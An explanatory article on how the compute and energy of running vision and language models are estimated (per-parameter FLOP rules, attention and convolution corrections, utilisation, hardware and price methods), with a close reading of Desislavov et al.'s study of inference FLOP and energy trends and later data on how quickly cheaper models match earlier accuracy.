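# Estimating the compute used to run vision and language models, and how it relates to training compute

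## How the compute of a trained model is counted

Training compute is the computation used to produce an AI model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it once trained. A developer trains a given model once, over weeks or months, and then runs it for as long as people use it to label photographs, answer questions or write code. Companies rarely publish how much they run their models, so outsiders estimate it, and almost every estimate starts from the same few rules for counting arithmetic operations.

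The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. A language model takes in text, coded as numbers, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The network is made up of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the products. Training adjusts these weights, also called parameters, example by example until the outputs are good, and after that they stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers to get an output.

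Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. In the usual design, a model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 500-word answer takes about 700 passes.

A single pass through a trained model takes very little compute compared with training, because the compute-intensive search for good weights is over. But a model is trained once and can then be run any number of times. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, the total compute used to run a model over its lifetime often greatly exceeds the compute used to train it.

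### Two operations per parameter

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. In the literature, "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" can each mean either the number of operations or the speed. Some papers count in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

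Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, one for each pair. For every weight the chip does one multiplication, input times weight, and one addition, to put the product into a running sum. That makes two million FLOP. Other steps in the layer are small by comparison, so for a language model with N parameters the sum over all layers comes to

forward pass ≈ 2N FLOP per token.

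Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding table out of N. The model looks up each token's list of numbers in this table, which takes almost no arithmetic.

The parameter count used to estimate compute should include only active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. This matters more today because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and a small routing step sends each token through a few of them. If a model has a trillion parameters and 30 billion are active for a given token, that token takes 60 billion FLOP, at 2 FLOP per active parameter. A count based on the full trillion would be more than thirty times too high. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, makes a similar correction for T5, an older model in which each token passes through only half of the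 parameters.

Operation counts can also differ by a factor of two, because many computer-vision papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count two. Anyone who combines the operation count from such a paper with the speed from a chip's data sheet will get half the true running time and energy. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, doubled the figures they took from such papers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, programs that count a model's operations as it runs, also report a multiply-add as one operation.

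### Six per parameter in training

Training starts with the same forward pass and then adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the error. For every layer this takes two further multiplications of the same size as the forward one. The first gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, which is what the training program needs in order to adjust them. The second gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the calculation needs in order to carry on to the layer before. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this from the chain rule of calculus. The backward pass thus costs 4N per token, the two passes together cost 6N, and for D training tokens

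training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6 for language models.

The formula of 6N operations per token is an approximation, and its least reliable part is the assumed ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute. Epoch AI found that this ratio is close to 2:1 for deep networks trained on large batches, but that it can lie anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1. A network's first layer, for instance, has no layer before it, so its backward pass needs one multiplication instead of two. This hardly matters in a network with dozens of layers. A larger discrepancy can arise when the chips execute more operations than the mathematics requires. Developers who are short of memory discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward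 pass, the chips execute about 8N operations per token, although the formula still gives 6N.

Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, whatever the size of the model. Total inference compute therefore equals training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it reaches the same total after 30 trillion tokens, or 30 days at a trillion tokens a day.

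The two formulas also explain Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the compute for one inference is close to the square root of the training compute. If developers increase D in step with N, then 6ND grows as N² and its square root grows as N, just as 2N does. The match is loose, since the square root in the example is 2.4 × 10¹², about twelve times the compute for one token.

### Where 2N fails

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. This comparison takes a large amount of compute, but 2N leaves it out because the comparison itself uses no parameters. The compute per token for this step grows with the length of the text.

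How much attention adds to the compute depends on the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of attention work to weight work as the text's length in tokens divided by eight times the width. For a model 8,192 wide, attention adds about 12% at 8,000 tokens and equals the weight work at about 65,500. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is 4,608 wide, the same formula puts this crossover near 37,000 tokens, though the source itself gives around 32,000. These figures assume that every token attends to the full text. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier tokens, which on average make up half the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, therefore halves the attention term, which doubles the crossover points.

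Leaving out attention made little difference in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, and the GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models covered. Coding agents can now work with 128,000 tokens of context. At that length, attention in the 8,192-wide model uses about as much compute as the weights do, even after the halving, so 2N gives only about half the total.

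2N is also too low for small models, because Kaplan and colleagues' N leaves out the last step of a forward pass, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, with their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and texts of 1,024 tokens, their formulas give 170 million FLOP per token for 2N, 77 million for scoring the vocabulary and 19 million for attention, so 2N is more than a third below the total. With 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same two terms add about 1% to 2N. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows more generally that, for models of a fixed shape, both corrections shrink relative to 2N as N grows.

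The 2N rule fails for many image networks because they use each weight many times in one pass. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Epoch AI gives the example of a layer with 16 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels and 5 channels deep, on an image of 400 by 400 pixels. The layer applies its 2,000 weights at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, which takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 160 million FLOP, whereas 2N would give 4,000. (Epoch AI's page prints about 10¹² for this layer because its worked calculation squares the image's height and width where the formula has the filter's size.) A safer rule, from the same page, is two FLOP per connection, counting a weight again each time the network reuses it.

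Training compute per parameter varies widely between networks. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) estimated that one training step on a single example takes 149 FLOP per parameter for a translation model and 1,111 for ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks. At six FLOP per use, the translation model uses each weight about 25 times and the ResNets use each weight about 185 times.

The number of positions depends on the size of the picture, so the compute does too. Doubling the height and width quadruples the FLOP without changing the parameter count. Newer image models often cut the picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. The 2N formula works per patch for these models, but a higher-resolution picture has more patches. A FLOP figure for an image model therefore means little without the resolution. For models that combine images and text, *ScAn-Bench* drops the formula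 and measures the forward pass with a profiler. This is reasonable because Epoch AI tested several profilers and found that many count the forward pass correctly, although its preferred one both overcounted and undercounted the backward pass.

### Reading, writing and waiting for memory

Under the 2N rule, a token the model reads takes the same compute as a token it writes, but the two take very different amounts of chip time.

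Answering a request has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The system stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text at every step. This store is called the KV cache, after the keys and values used in attention. The cache is large. How To Scale Your Model puts it at 8 gibibytes for a text of 8,192 tokens in a mid-sized model.

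A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. During prefill, each fetched weight is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, each fetched weight is used for only one token per user, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by running many users' requests together, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. As imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, this helps only with the weights, since each user has a separate KV cache.

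Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. For training, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. The estimates it collects range from 10%, where little effort goes into optimisation, to 75% for some convolutional networks on a single chip. Among the estimates for training spread over many chips, the highest is a reported 62%. Inference has no comparable default. Its utilisation depends on the mix of prefill and decode, how many requests run together and how long they are.

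### Three routes to a total

The most direct way to estimate the total compute is to multiply the operations per input by the volume of use. For a language model, this is 2N times the number of tokens read and written, where N is the number of active parameters, with a correction for attention when texts are long. The parameter count is public for openly released models, and there is some evidence for estimating it even for closed ones. The token count is usually the larger source of error. Companies that publish token counts at all tend to give a single total, which can combine input with output and large models with small ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) faces a similar problem when it compares the world's demand for tokens with supply, because the average size of the models behind the demand is unknown.

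A second method starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds.

Epoch AI used chip time to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's Image GPT, which took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak depends on the number format, and using the figure for the wrong format can cause a large error. Among chips in papers from 2021, the average peak was 5.7 times higher for 16-bit numbers than for 32-bit ones. An estimator can look up the right peak, but utilisation is harder to determine and is the largest source of error for inference. For a few training runs, Epoch AI could count both by operations and by chip time, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Such close agreement is unlikely for chips that mostly run decode. An estimator also has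 to know what share of the chips serves users, since the same hardware can train models.

Peak speed can also understate growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times while the chips' total 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6 times. The higher figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

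The remaining method divides the money or energy spent on inference by the amount needed per FLOP. It is useful when a company's accounts or power bill are better known than its hardware. The total must cover only inference, which accounts often do not separate from training. The amount per FLOP is less certain than the total because it depends on utilisation. If a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation but only 1.8 × 10¹⁷ at 10%. Prices also change over time. In data on chips released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that the FLOP/s a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. On that trend, a five-year-old price per FLOP would be about four times too high.

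Researchers often estimate the energy per FLOP, in joules, by dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed. This assumes that the chip never waits for data from memory. Real chips draw power while they wait, and a data centre's metered energy use also includes cooling.

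## Operations per image and per text in the study by Desislavov et al.

By 2021, several papers had reported that the number of parameters in neural networks was growing exponentially. Desislavov and colleagues asked whether the energy needed to run the networks was growing at the same pace. They estimated how many operations a trained network performs on one image or short text, then converted the operations to joules. They chose inference over training because a deployed network runs repeatedly, and they cite an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of costs.

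The figures below come from the 2021 version of the study. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) published a revised version in the journal *Sustainable Computing* as *Trends in AI inference energy consumption*. In the acknowledgements, they thank the reviewers for significantly improving the paper, so its tables may differ in places from the 2021 ones.

### How the authors built the dataset

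For images, the study uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the standard test, a network sorts 50,000 of them into 1,000 classes, and its top-1 accuracy is the share for which its highest-scoring label is correct. Desislavov et al. picked about 90 entries by popularity and accuracy. They judged popularity by Google Scholar citations and mentions in other papers, and gave accuracy more weight for recent networks, which had had little time to gather citations. The later years of the dataset therefore lean towards networks that set accuracy records, and the dataset doesn't measure which networks companies actually ran.

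The accuracy and FLOP figures in a paper don't always describe the same computation. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image. Papers usually report the FLOP of a single pass, so a ten-crop accuracy takes ten times the stated compute. The study uses one-crop accuracy throughout. It also takes the FLOP at the test resolution, which can be well above the training resolution.

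Desislavov et al. double the multiply-add counts from vision papers, which affects most of their image data. For example, Tan and Le (2019) list EfficientNet-B1 at 0.70 billion operations, and Desislavov et al. list it at 1.40 GFLOP (billion FLOP). *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining* (2025) lists ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, at 17.6 billion multiply-adds, or 35.1 GFLOP. For the older networks ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-169, Inception V3 and Xception, twice Tan and Le's count is within 8% of Desislavov et al.'s figure.

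For language, Desislavov et al. used all 19 models since 2017 for which they found a published estimate of inference FLOP. Many of these estimates come from *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a training method for text models that explains its counting rules in an appendix. The estimates for the largest models come from an early version of *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Desislavov et al. did not adjust the language figures, because *ELECTRA* already counts a multiply-add as two operations and they found very similar numbers for the same models in other papers.

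### Image networks from 2012 to 2021

AlexNet labelled 56.5% of the pictures correctly, using 1.42 GFLOP per picture. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained with the Meta Pseudo Labels method, reached 90.2% with an estimated 1,040 GFLOP, about 730 times as many. ViT-G/14, a vision transformer with nearly two billion parameters from *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), reached 90.45% with about 5,270 GFLOP, about five times as many as EfficientNet-L2.

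The most accurate entry in the dataset for each year is:

| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy | GFLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.42 |
| 2013 | ZFNet-b | 63.6% | 4.96 |
| 2014 | VGG-19 | 72.4% | 39.3 |
| 2015 | Inception V3 | 78.8% | 11.5 |
| 2016 | Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.1% | 26.4 |
| 2017 | PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | 50 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32×48d | 85.4% | 306 |
| 2019 | NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.4% | 1,040 |
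| 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels L2 | 90.2% | 1,040 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 5,270 |

The dataset dates Meta Pseudo Labels to March 2020, but the study's text gives 2021 for its 90.2% result. The text is probably right, because *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) compares this result with a vision transformer that the dataset dates to October 2020. Correcting the date hardly changes the trend.

The study draws two trend lines through its FLOP figures on a logarithmic scale. The line through the most accurate network of each year is much steeper than the line through all the networks. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the ten values above gives growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The median entry rose from 11.5 GFLOP in 2015 to 43 GFLOP in 2021, roughly a fourfold increase, while the most accurate entry rose about 460-fold.

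The lines diverge because researchers design networks for different purposes. A team trying to set a record makes its network deeper and wider and feeds it larger pictures, however much compute that takes. Other teams design for phones, or publish a new design in several sizes so that users can pick one that suits the compute they have. EfficientNet came in eight sizes, from 0.78 to 74 GFLOP, and each counts as a separate entry in the all-networks line. That line therefore depends on how many small variants researchers publish and which of them the study included. It is a poor guide to the average compute per picture in use, because that average depends on how many pictures each network processes.

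Accuracy also rose a great deal at similar compute per image. Among networks close to AlexNet's 1.42 GFLOP, MobileNet reached 70.6% in 2017, a version of MobileNetV2 reached 74.7% in 2018 and EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% in 2019. Later in 2019, NoisyStudent-B1 reached 81.5% at 1.40 GFLOP, 25 points above AlexNet. It is the same network as EfficientNet-B1, but its developers also trained it on photographs from a collection of 300 million without human labels. The extra data increases training compute but not compute per image, so part of the apparent gain in inference efficiency came from additional training.

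### The estimates for the two largest networks

The 1,040 GFLOP for EfficientNet-L2 is an extrapolation from a smaller network in the same family. Tan and Le built the family by starting from a small network and enlarging its depth (the number of layers), its width (the number of channels in each layer) and the resolution of its input together. In an ordinary convolutional network, twice the depth means twice the FLOP. Twice the width means four times the FLOP, because every layer has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Twice the resolution also means four times the FLOP. The effects multiply, so

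FLOP ∝ d × w² × r²,

where d, w and r stand for depth, width and resolution. EfficientNet-B7 takes 74 GFLOP, with a depth factor of 3.1, a width factor of 2.0 and pictures 600 pixels on a side. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) gives 5.3, 4.3 and 800 for L2. The estimate is then

74 × (5.3/3.1) × (4.3/2.0)² × (800/600)² = 74 × 1.71 × 2.15² × 1.33² ≈ 1,040 GFLOP.

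The study prints the scaling relation as a sum, d + w² + r², but its own calculation multiplies the terms. Tan and Le write that FLOP are proportional to "d, w², r²", and the plus signs may be a miscopying of those commas. The printed formula would make L2's compute only 2.7 times B7's, or about 200 GFLOP, which is far too low. The product agrees with the Noisy Student paper, which reports that L2's training time was about five times B7's. L2 was trained on smaller images, 475 pixels on a side, and at that size the product is 1.71 × 2.15² × (475/600)² = 4.95.

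Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_l2.ns_jft_in1k*, a data sheet on a site that hosts trained models, now lists a direct count of 479.1 billion multiply-adds at 800 by 800 pixels. That is 958 GFLOP, so the study's estimate is about 8.5% too high. One likely reason is that EfficientNets also contain convolutions that filter each channel separately, whose compute grows with the width rather than with its square.

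The 1,040 GFLOP figure is less certain for the 90.2% result than for the network itself. The study gives Meta Pseudo Labels the same figure as NoisyStudent-L2 because they share an architecture. This assumes test images 800 pixels on a side, but *Meta Pseudo Labels* trained at 512 pixels. If its test images were also 512 pixels on a side, the estimate would fall to about 430 GFLOP.

For ViT-G/14, Desislavov et al. started from two published counts, 965.3 GFLOP at 224 pixels and 2,859.9 at 384. They assumed that the test resolution was 518 pixels, the size used in the last stage of training, and multiplied the larger count by (518/384)². This gives 5,204 GFLOP, although the study reports 5,270. Scaling with the square of the resolution slightly underestimates a transformer's compute, because attention work grows faster than the number of patches. A formula with terms for the number of patches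 and its square, fitted to the two published counts, gives about 5,650 GFLOP, roughly 7% more than the study reports. This difference hardly matters in a comparison with AlexNet, where the ratio is in the thousands.

### Parameters as a guide to compute

The study responds to literature on model growth that mostly counts parameters. Across the dataset, the correlation between parameters and FLOP is 0.772 for convolutional networks and 0.994 for transformers. The number of times a convolutional network reuses each weight depends on its design and the image size. AlexNet has 61 million parameters and MobileNet has 4.2 million, yet AlexNet uses only 25% more FLOP. A vision transformer with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per patch, so FLOP are roughly proportional to parameters across models that process a similar number of patches.

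The correlation of 0.994 is partly due to one extreme point, ViT-G/14, which has five times the parameters and eight times the FLOP of the next-largest transformer in the table. Recalculating from the table without it gives a correlation of about 0.96, which is still high. But for transformers too, image resolution can change the FLOP without a matching change in parameters. The dataset lists DeiT-base, which has 86 million parameters, at 36 GFLOP for images of ordinary size and 112 GFLOP for images 384 pixels on a side.

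### How quickly cheaper networks catch up

The finding that later work has most reason to test is about timing. According to the study, a record-setting network usually takes a huge number of FLOP, and within a couple of years another one reaches similar accuracy with far fewer. The dataset contains several clear cases:

| Costly network | GFLOP | Later network at least as accurate | GFLOP | Months later | Fall in FLOP per year |
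|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (72.4%) | 39.3 | MobileNetV2 1.4 (74.7%) | 1.18 | 40 | 2.8× |
| PNASNet-5 (82.9%) | 50 | EfficientNet-B4 (82.9%) | 8.4 | 18 | 3.3× |
| AmoebaNet-A (83.9%) | 208 | EfficientNet-B6 (84.0%) | 38 | 16 | 3.7× |
| ResNeXt-101 32×48d (85.4%) | 306 | NoisyStudent-B5 (86.1%) | 19.8 | 18 | 6.0× |

Each row compares a compute-heavy network with one of its most efficient successors, so the table shows how quickly the best designs improved, not the field's average. For those designs, the claim of a couple of years holds well up to about 86% accuracy.

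Above that level, the data end too early to show whether later networks match the same accuracy with much less compute. NoisyStudent-L2 reached 88.4% in November 2019 with 1,040 GFLOP. Four months later, FixEfficientNet-L2 reached 88.5% with 585 GFLOP, but it is the same architecture tested on smaller images. By mid-2021, no network in the dataset had reached 88.4% with less than 585 GFLOP. Desislavov et al. conclude that ordinary users can have steadily better results at nearly constant energy, but this extrapolates from earlier generations of networks to the most compute-intensive one.

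Reducing FLOP also doesn't always increase speed by the same factor. EfficientNet-B1 uses about a sixteenth of the operations of ResNet-152, an older and slightly less accurate network, but Tan and Le measured it as only 5.7 times faster. FLOP are a better measure of speed when comparing networks of the same type. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) compared vision transformers of different shapes and found a correlation of about 0.99 between their GFLOP and the hours they took on Google's TPU chips.

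### Language models and the GLUE test

For language models, the study uses GLUE, a set of nine tasks on sentences, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models scored on GLUE read the whole text in one pass and output a label, so they have no decode stage. The study counts FLOP for an input of 128 tokens, about the length of a short email.

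BERT-Large, a Google model from October 2018, takes 79 GFLOP for such an input and scores 82.1. Seventeen months later, ELECTRA-Base scored 83.5 with 29 GFLOP. The gain came from training, since the older BERT-Base is the same size and also takes 29 GFLOP but scores 79.6. ELECTRA-Large has the same architecture as BERT-Large, and the study gives it the same FLOP figure, but it scores 88.6. The first GPT model scored 75.1, and 21 months later ELECTRA-Small scored 78.0 with an eighth of the compute. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2.0 per year in the BERT-Large comparison and 3.2 per year in the GPT comparison, similar to the slower image cases.

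This is little evidence for a general claim. Only 11 of the 19 models have a GLUE score, and the scores are not strictly comparable, because many leave out one of the nine tasks and one comes from a different part of the test data. None of the scored models takes more than 79 GFLOP. GPT-2, GPT-3 and the other very large models have no score in the dataset, so it contains no evidence on whether a small model could match them. The language data also end in June 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out.

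### Growth per text and growth per token

The language trend looks far steeper than the image trend, partly because the figures are for inputs of different lengths. ELMo, from February 2018, takes 26 GFLOP for an input of 128 tokens, and GPT-3, from May 2020, takes 740,000 GFLOP for 2,048 tokens, a 28,000-fold rise. Per token, the rise is about 1,800-fold, from 0.203 GFLOP to 361. The number of parameters rose by nearly the same factor, from 96 million to 175 billion.

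The study labels its trend plot as GFLOP per token, although its text and table give GFLOP per input. The plot marks each model's input length, so a careful reader can correct for the differences, but the trend lines are fitted across models with different input lengths. This has the largest effect where input length changes most. From BERT-Large to GPT-2, released four months later, FLOP per input rose 43-fold, while FLOP per token rose only 5.4-fold.

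The per-token figure is the better measure of how models have changed. Longer inputs take more compute, but 2,048 tokens was the longest text GPT-3 could handle, not the length of a typical request. Even the corrected growth is very fast, which is in line with *AI and Memory Wall*, which reports that the parameter counts of leading transformers grew 410-fold every two years.

### Testing the 2N rule on the study's figures

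Dividing by the input length also allows a test of the 2N rule. The table compares the study's count per token with twice the parameter count it lists:

| Model | Input tokens | GFLOP per input | GFLOP per token | 2N, in GFLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 128 | 29 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Large | 128 | 79 | 0.617 | 0.670 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 3,400 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 1.11 |
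| Megatron | 1,024 | 18,000 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 1.06 |
| T-NLG | 1,024 | 36,000 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 740,000 | 361 | 350 | 1.03 |
| SqueezeBERT | 128 | 7.42 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.57 |
| ALBERT-xxl | 512 | 2,500 | 4.88 | 0.47 | 10.4 |

The 2N rule is 3% to 10% too low for the large GPT-style models, and attention accounts for most of the gap. The ratio of attention work to weight work in these models is the text's length divided by six times the width (six rather than eight, because their layers have fewer weights for a given width). Attention therefore adds about 3% to the weight work for GPT-3 (texts of 2,048 tokens, width of 12,288) and about 11% for GPT-2 (texts of 1,024 tokens, width of 1,600). The published counts are also calculated, by summing over the parts of each network, so their agreement with the rule shows that 2N is a good shortcut for that sum but doesn't test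 how many operations a chip executes.

ALBERT-xxl is an exception to the rule because its layers all share one set of weights, so the model uses each weight about a dozen times per token. It needs more than seven times as many FLOP per token as BERT-Large, even though it has 30% fewer parameters.

SqueezeBERT misses in the other direction, partly because of how operations are counted. Nearly half of its 51 million parameters are in the embedding table, which takes almost no arithmetic. BERT-Base has an equally large table and still matches 2N, because *ELECTRA* counts the lookup as if the chip multiplied by the entire table. That adds about 6 GFLOP to a 128-token input. The dataset lists ALBERT-base, whose layers have the same dimensions as BERT-Base's, at 22.5 GFLOP and BERT-Base at 29, and the lookup accounts for nearly all of the difference. Comparisons between small language models in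 the dataset can therefore be off by a fifth or more when the figures come from papers with different conventions, as these two do. The ELECTRA comparisons above don't have this problem, because all their counts follow *ELECTRA*'s rules.

### What later data say about catching up

Developers of leading models no longer publish parameter counts, so later studies mostly track prices instead. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens a model used on a test to get the price of running that test. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On hard science questions and competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The result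 for software tasks looked similar but was based on only 21 data points.

Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, which should sell close to cost because any company can offer them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3 times a year, close to most of the factors from the 2021 dataset. The price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, which also matches the second half of the 2021 finding.

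The factor of 3 is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but objects that the estimate rests on two tests and a few public models over a short time. For image recognition, it cites an earlier estimate that the training compute for a fixed ImageNet accuracy halved every 9 months (with an interval from 4 to 25 months), or fell 2.5-fold a year. The pace also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. In Gundlach and colleagues' data on science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

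These studies count tokens because the compute per answer now depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as on the operations per pass. An image classifier runs once per picture, so two equally accurate networks differ only in the FLOP of that pass. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared 14 public models that answer questions about pictures, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters (N). It estimated the compute per correct answer as 2N times the number of tokens written, divided by the accuracy. Among models of similar size, this compute differed mostly because of the length of the answers.

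## From operations to energy, and the forecast per person

Desislavov and colleagues turned operations into energy with a single division. A chip's efficiency is its speed divided by its power. A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel and efficiency comes out in FLOP per joule. The energy of one inference is then

joules = FLOP per forward pass ÷ FLOP per joule.

The FLOP are the counts per image and per text from the study's first step. Efficiency is harder to determine because a network can run on many chips and papers rarely report the energy of a single inference. The study plots the efficiency of Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs) against their launch dates, fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and uses the line's value at each network's release date. The result is an estimate of the energy a network used when it was new. AlexNet's 1.42 GFLOP take about 0.09 joules on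 a GTX 680, a chip from the same spring, but 0.011 joules on an A100 from 2020.

### Nvidia's chips from 2010 to 2021

For each chip the study records the launch date, the peak speed and the thermal design power, which is roughly the most power the chip draws under sustained load. The oldest, the GTX 580 from 2010, has a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a rated power of 244 watts, which gives 6.5 GFLOP per joule. The table shows how efficiency developed from there:

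| Chip | Launch | Rated power | GFLOP per joule at peak | Adjusted, vision | Adjusted, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 244 W | 6.5 | – | – |
| Tesla M40 | 2015 | 250 W | 27 | – | – |
| V100 | 2018 | 300 W | 417 | 119 | 138 |
| T4 | 2018 | 70 W | 929 | 312 | 365 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 780 | 131 | 183 |

The last three chips need an adjustment because they have tensor cores, special units that multiply blocks of 16-bit numbers quickly. In theory, these units make the V100 eight times as fast as with ordinary 32-bit numbers. A real network gains much less, since some of its operations can't use them. Desislavov and colleagues therefore looked up Nvidia's measurements of how many images or texts each chip processed per second. With mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers where possible and 32-bit ones where necessary, the V100 ran vision networks 2.27 times as fast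 as with 32-bit numbers alone, and language models 2.64 times as fast.

Nvidia had published no 32-bit measurements for the A100, so the study compares it with the V100 instead. With mixed precision the A100 was 3.33 times as fast as the V100 in 32-bit mode for vision and 4.67 times as fast for language. The V100's 32-bit peak is 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so for vision

15.7 × 10¹² × 3.33 ÷ 400 W ≈ 131 GFLOP per joule,

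and the same sum with 4.67 gives 183 for language. Without the adjustment, every energy estimate for the A100 would be four to six times lower.

The language figure is an average of only four measurements, which range from 2.55 to 7.77. Using just one of them would give an estimate for the A100 between 100 and 305 GFLOP per joule, depending on the measurement.

From the GTX 580 to the A100, efficiency for vision rose 20-fold in just under nine and a half years, or about 38% a year. Progress was uneven, and the A100 was only 10% more efficient for vision than the V100 from two years earlier. The T4 is far above the fitted line because Nvidia designed it for inference, with a rated power of only 70 watts. By this method of estimation, the T4, available in 2018, used less than half as much energy per operation as the A100 did two years later.

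### One image and one long text

EfficientNet-L2 needs 1,040 GFLOP per image, which takes 1,040 ÷ 131 ≈ 8 joules on an A100, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for less than a second. GPT-3 needs 740,000 GFLOP for 2,048 tokens, which takes 740,000 ÷ 183 ≈ 4,000 joules, or about 2 joules per token.

Both results assume near-full utilisation. The adjustment corrects for the gain from tensor cores, but it still starts from the V100's peak 32-bit speed, which real networks don't reach. The estimates also cover only the GPU, not the rest of the server or the cooling.

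Nvidia's measurements, which the study reprints, allow a rough check of the formula. An A100 labelled 1,418 images per second with EfficientNet-B4, a smaller relative of L2. If the chip drew its full 400 watts, it used 0.28 joules per image. The formula gives 8.4 ÷ 131 = 0.064 joules, less than a quarter of that. If L2 ran at the same number of operations per second as B4, it would use about 35 joules per image rather than 8.

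The GPT-3 figure is optimistic for other reasons too. With 175 billion parameters at two bytes each, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, and an A100 has only 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. So at least five chips have to share the work and pass intermediate results to each other, which takes time and power. The estimate of 4,000 joules is also for reading 2,048 tokens in one pass, and writing that many, one at a time, would take considerably more energy.

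### Flat for most networks, exponential for the best

If chips become 38% more efficient every year, a network can use 38% more operations every year at constant energy. The operations used by the most accurate image networks grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, so the energy they used still rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For the median network in the dataset, operations grew by about 25% a year, a little less than chip efficiency.

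In 2015, the median entry and the most accurate one both used about 0.42 joules on a Tesla M40. By 2021, the median entry used 0.33 joules on an A100, while the most accurate, ViT-G/14, used 40. Operations for the most accurate entry rose 460-fold over that period, but better chips limited the rise in energy to about 96-fold.

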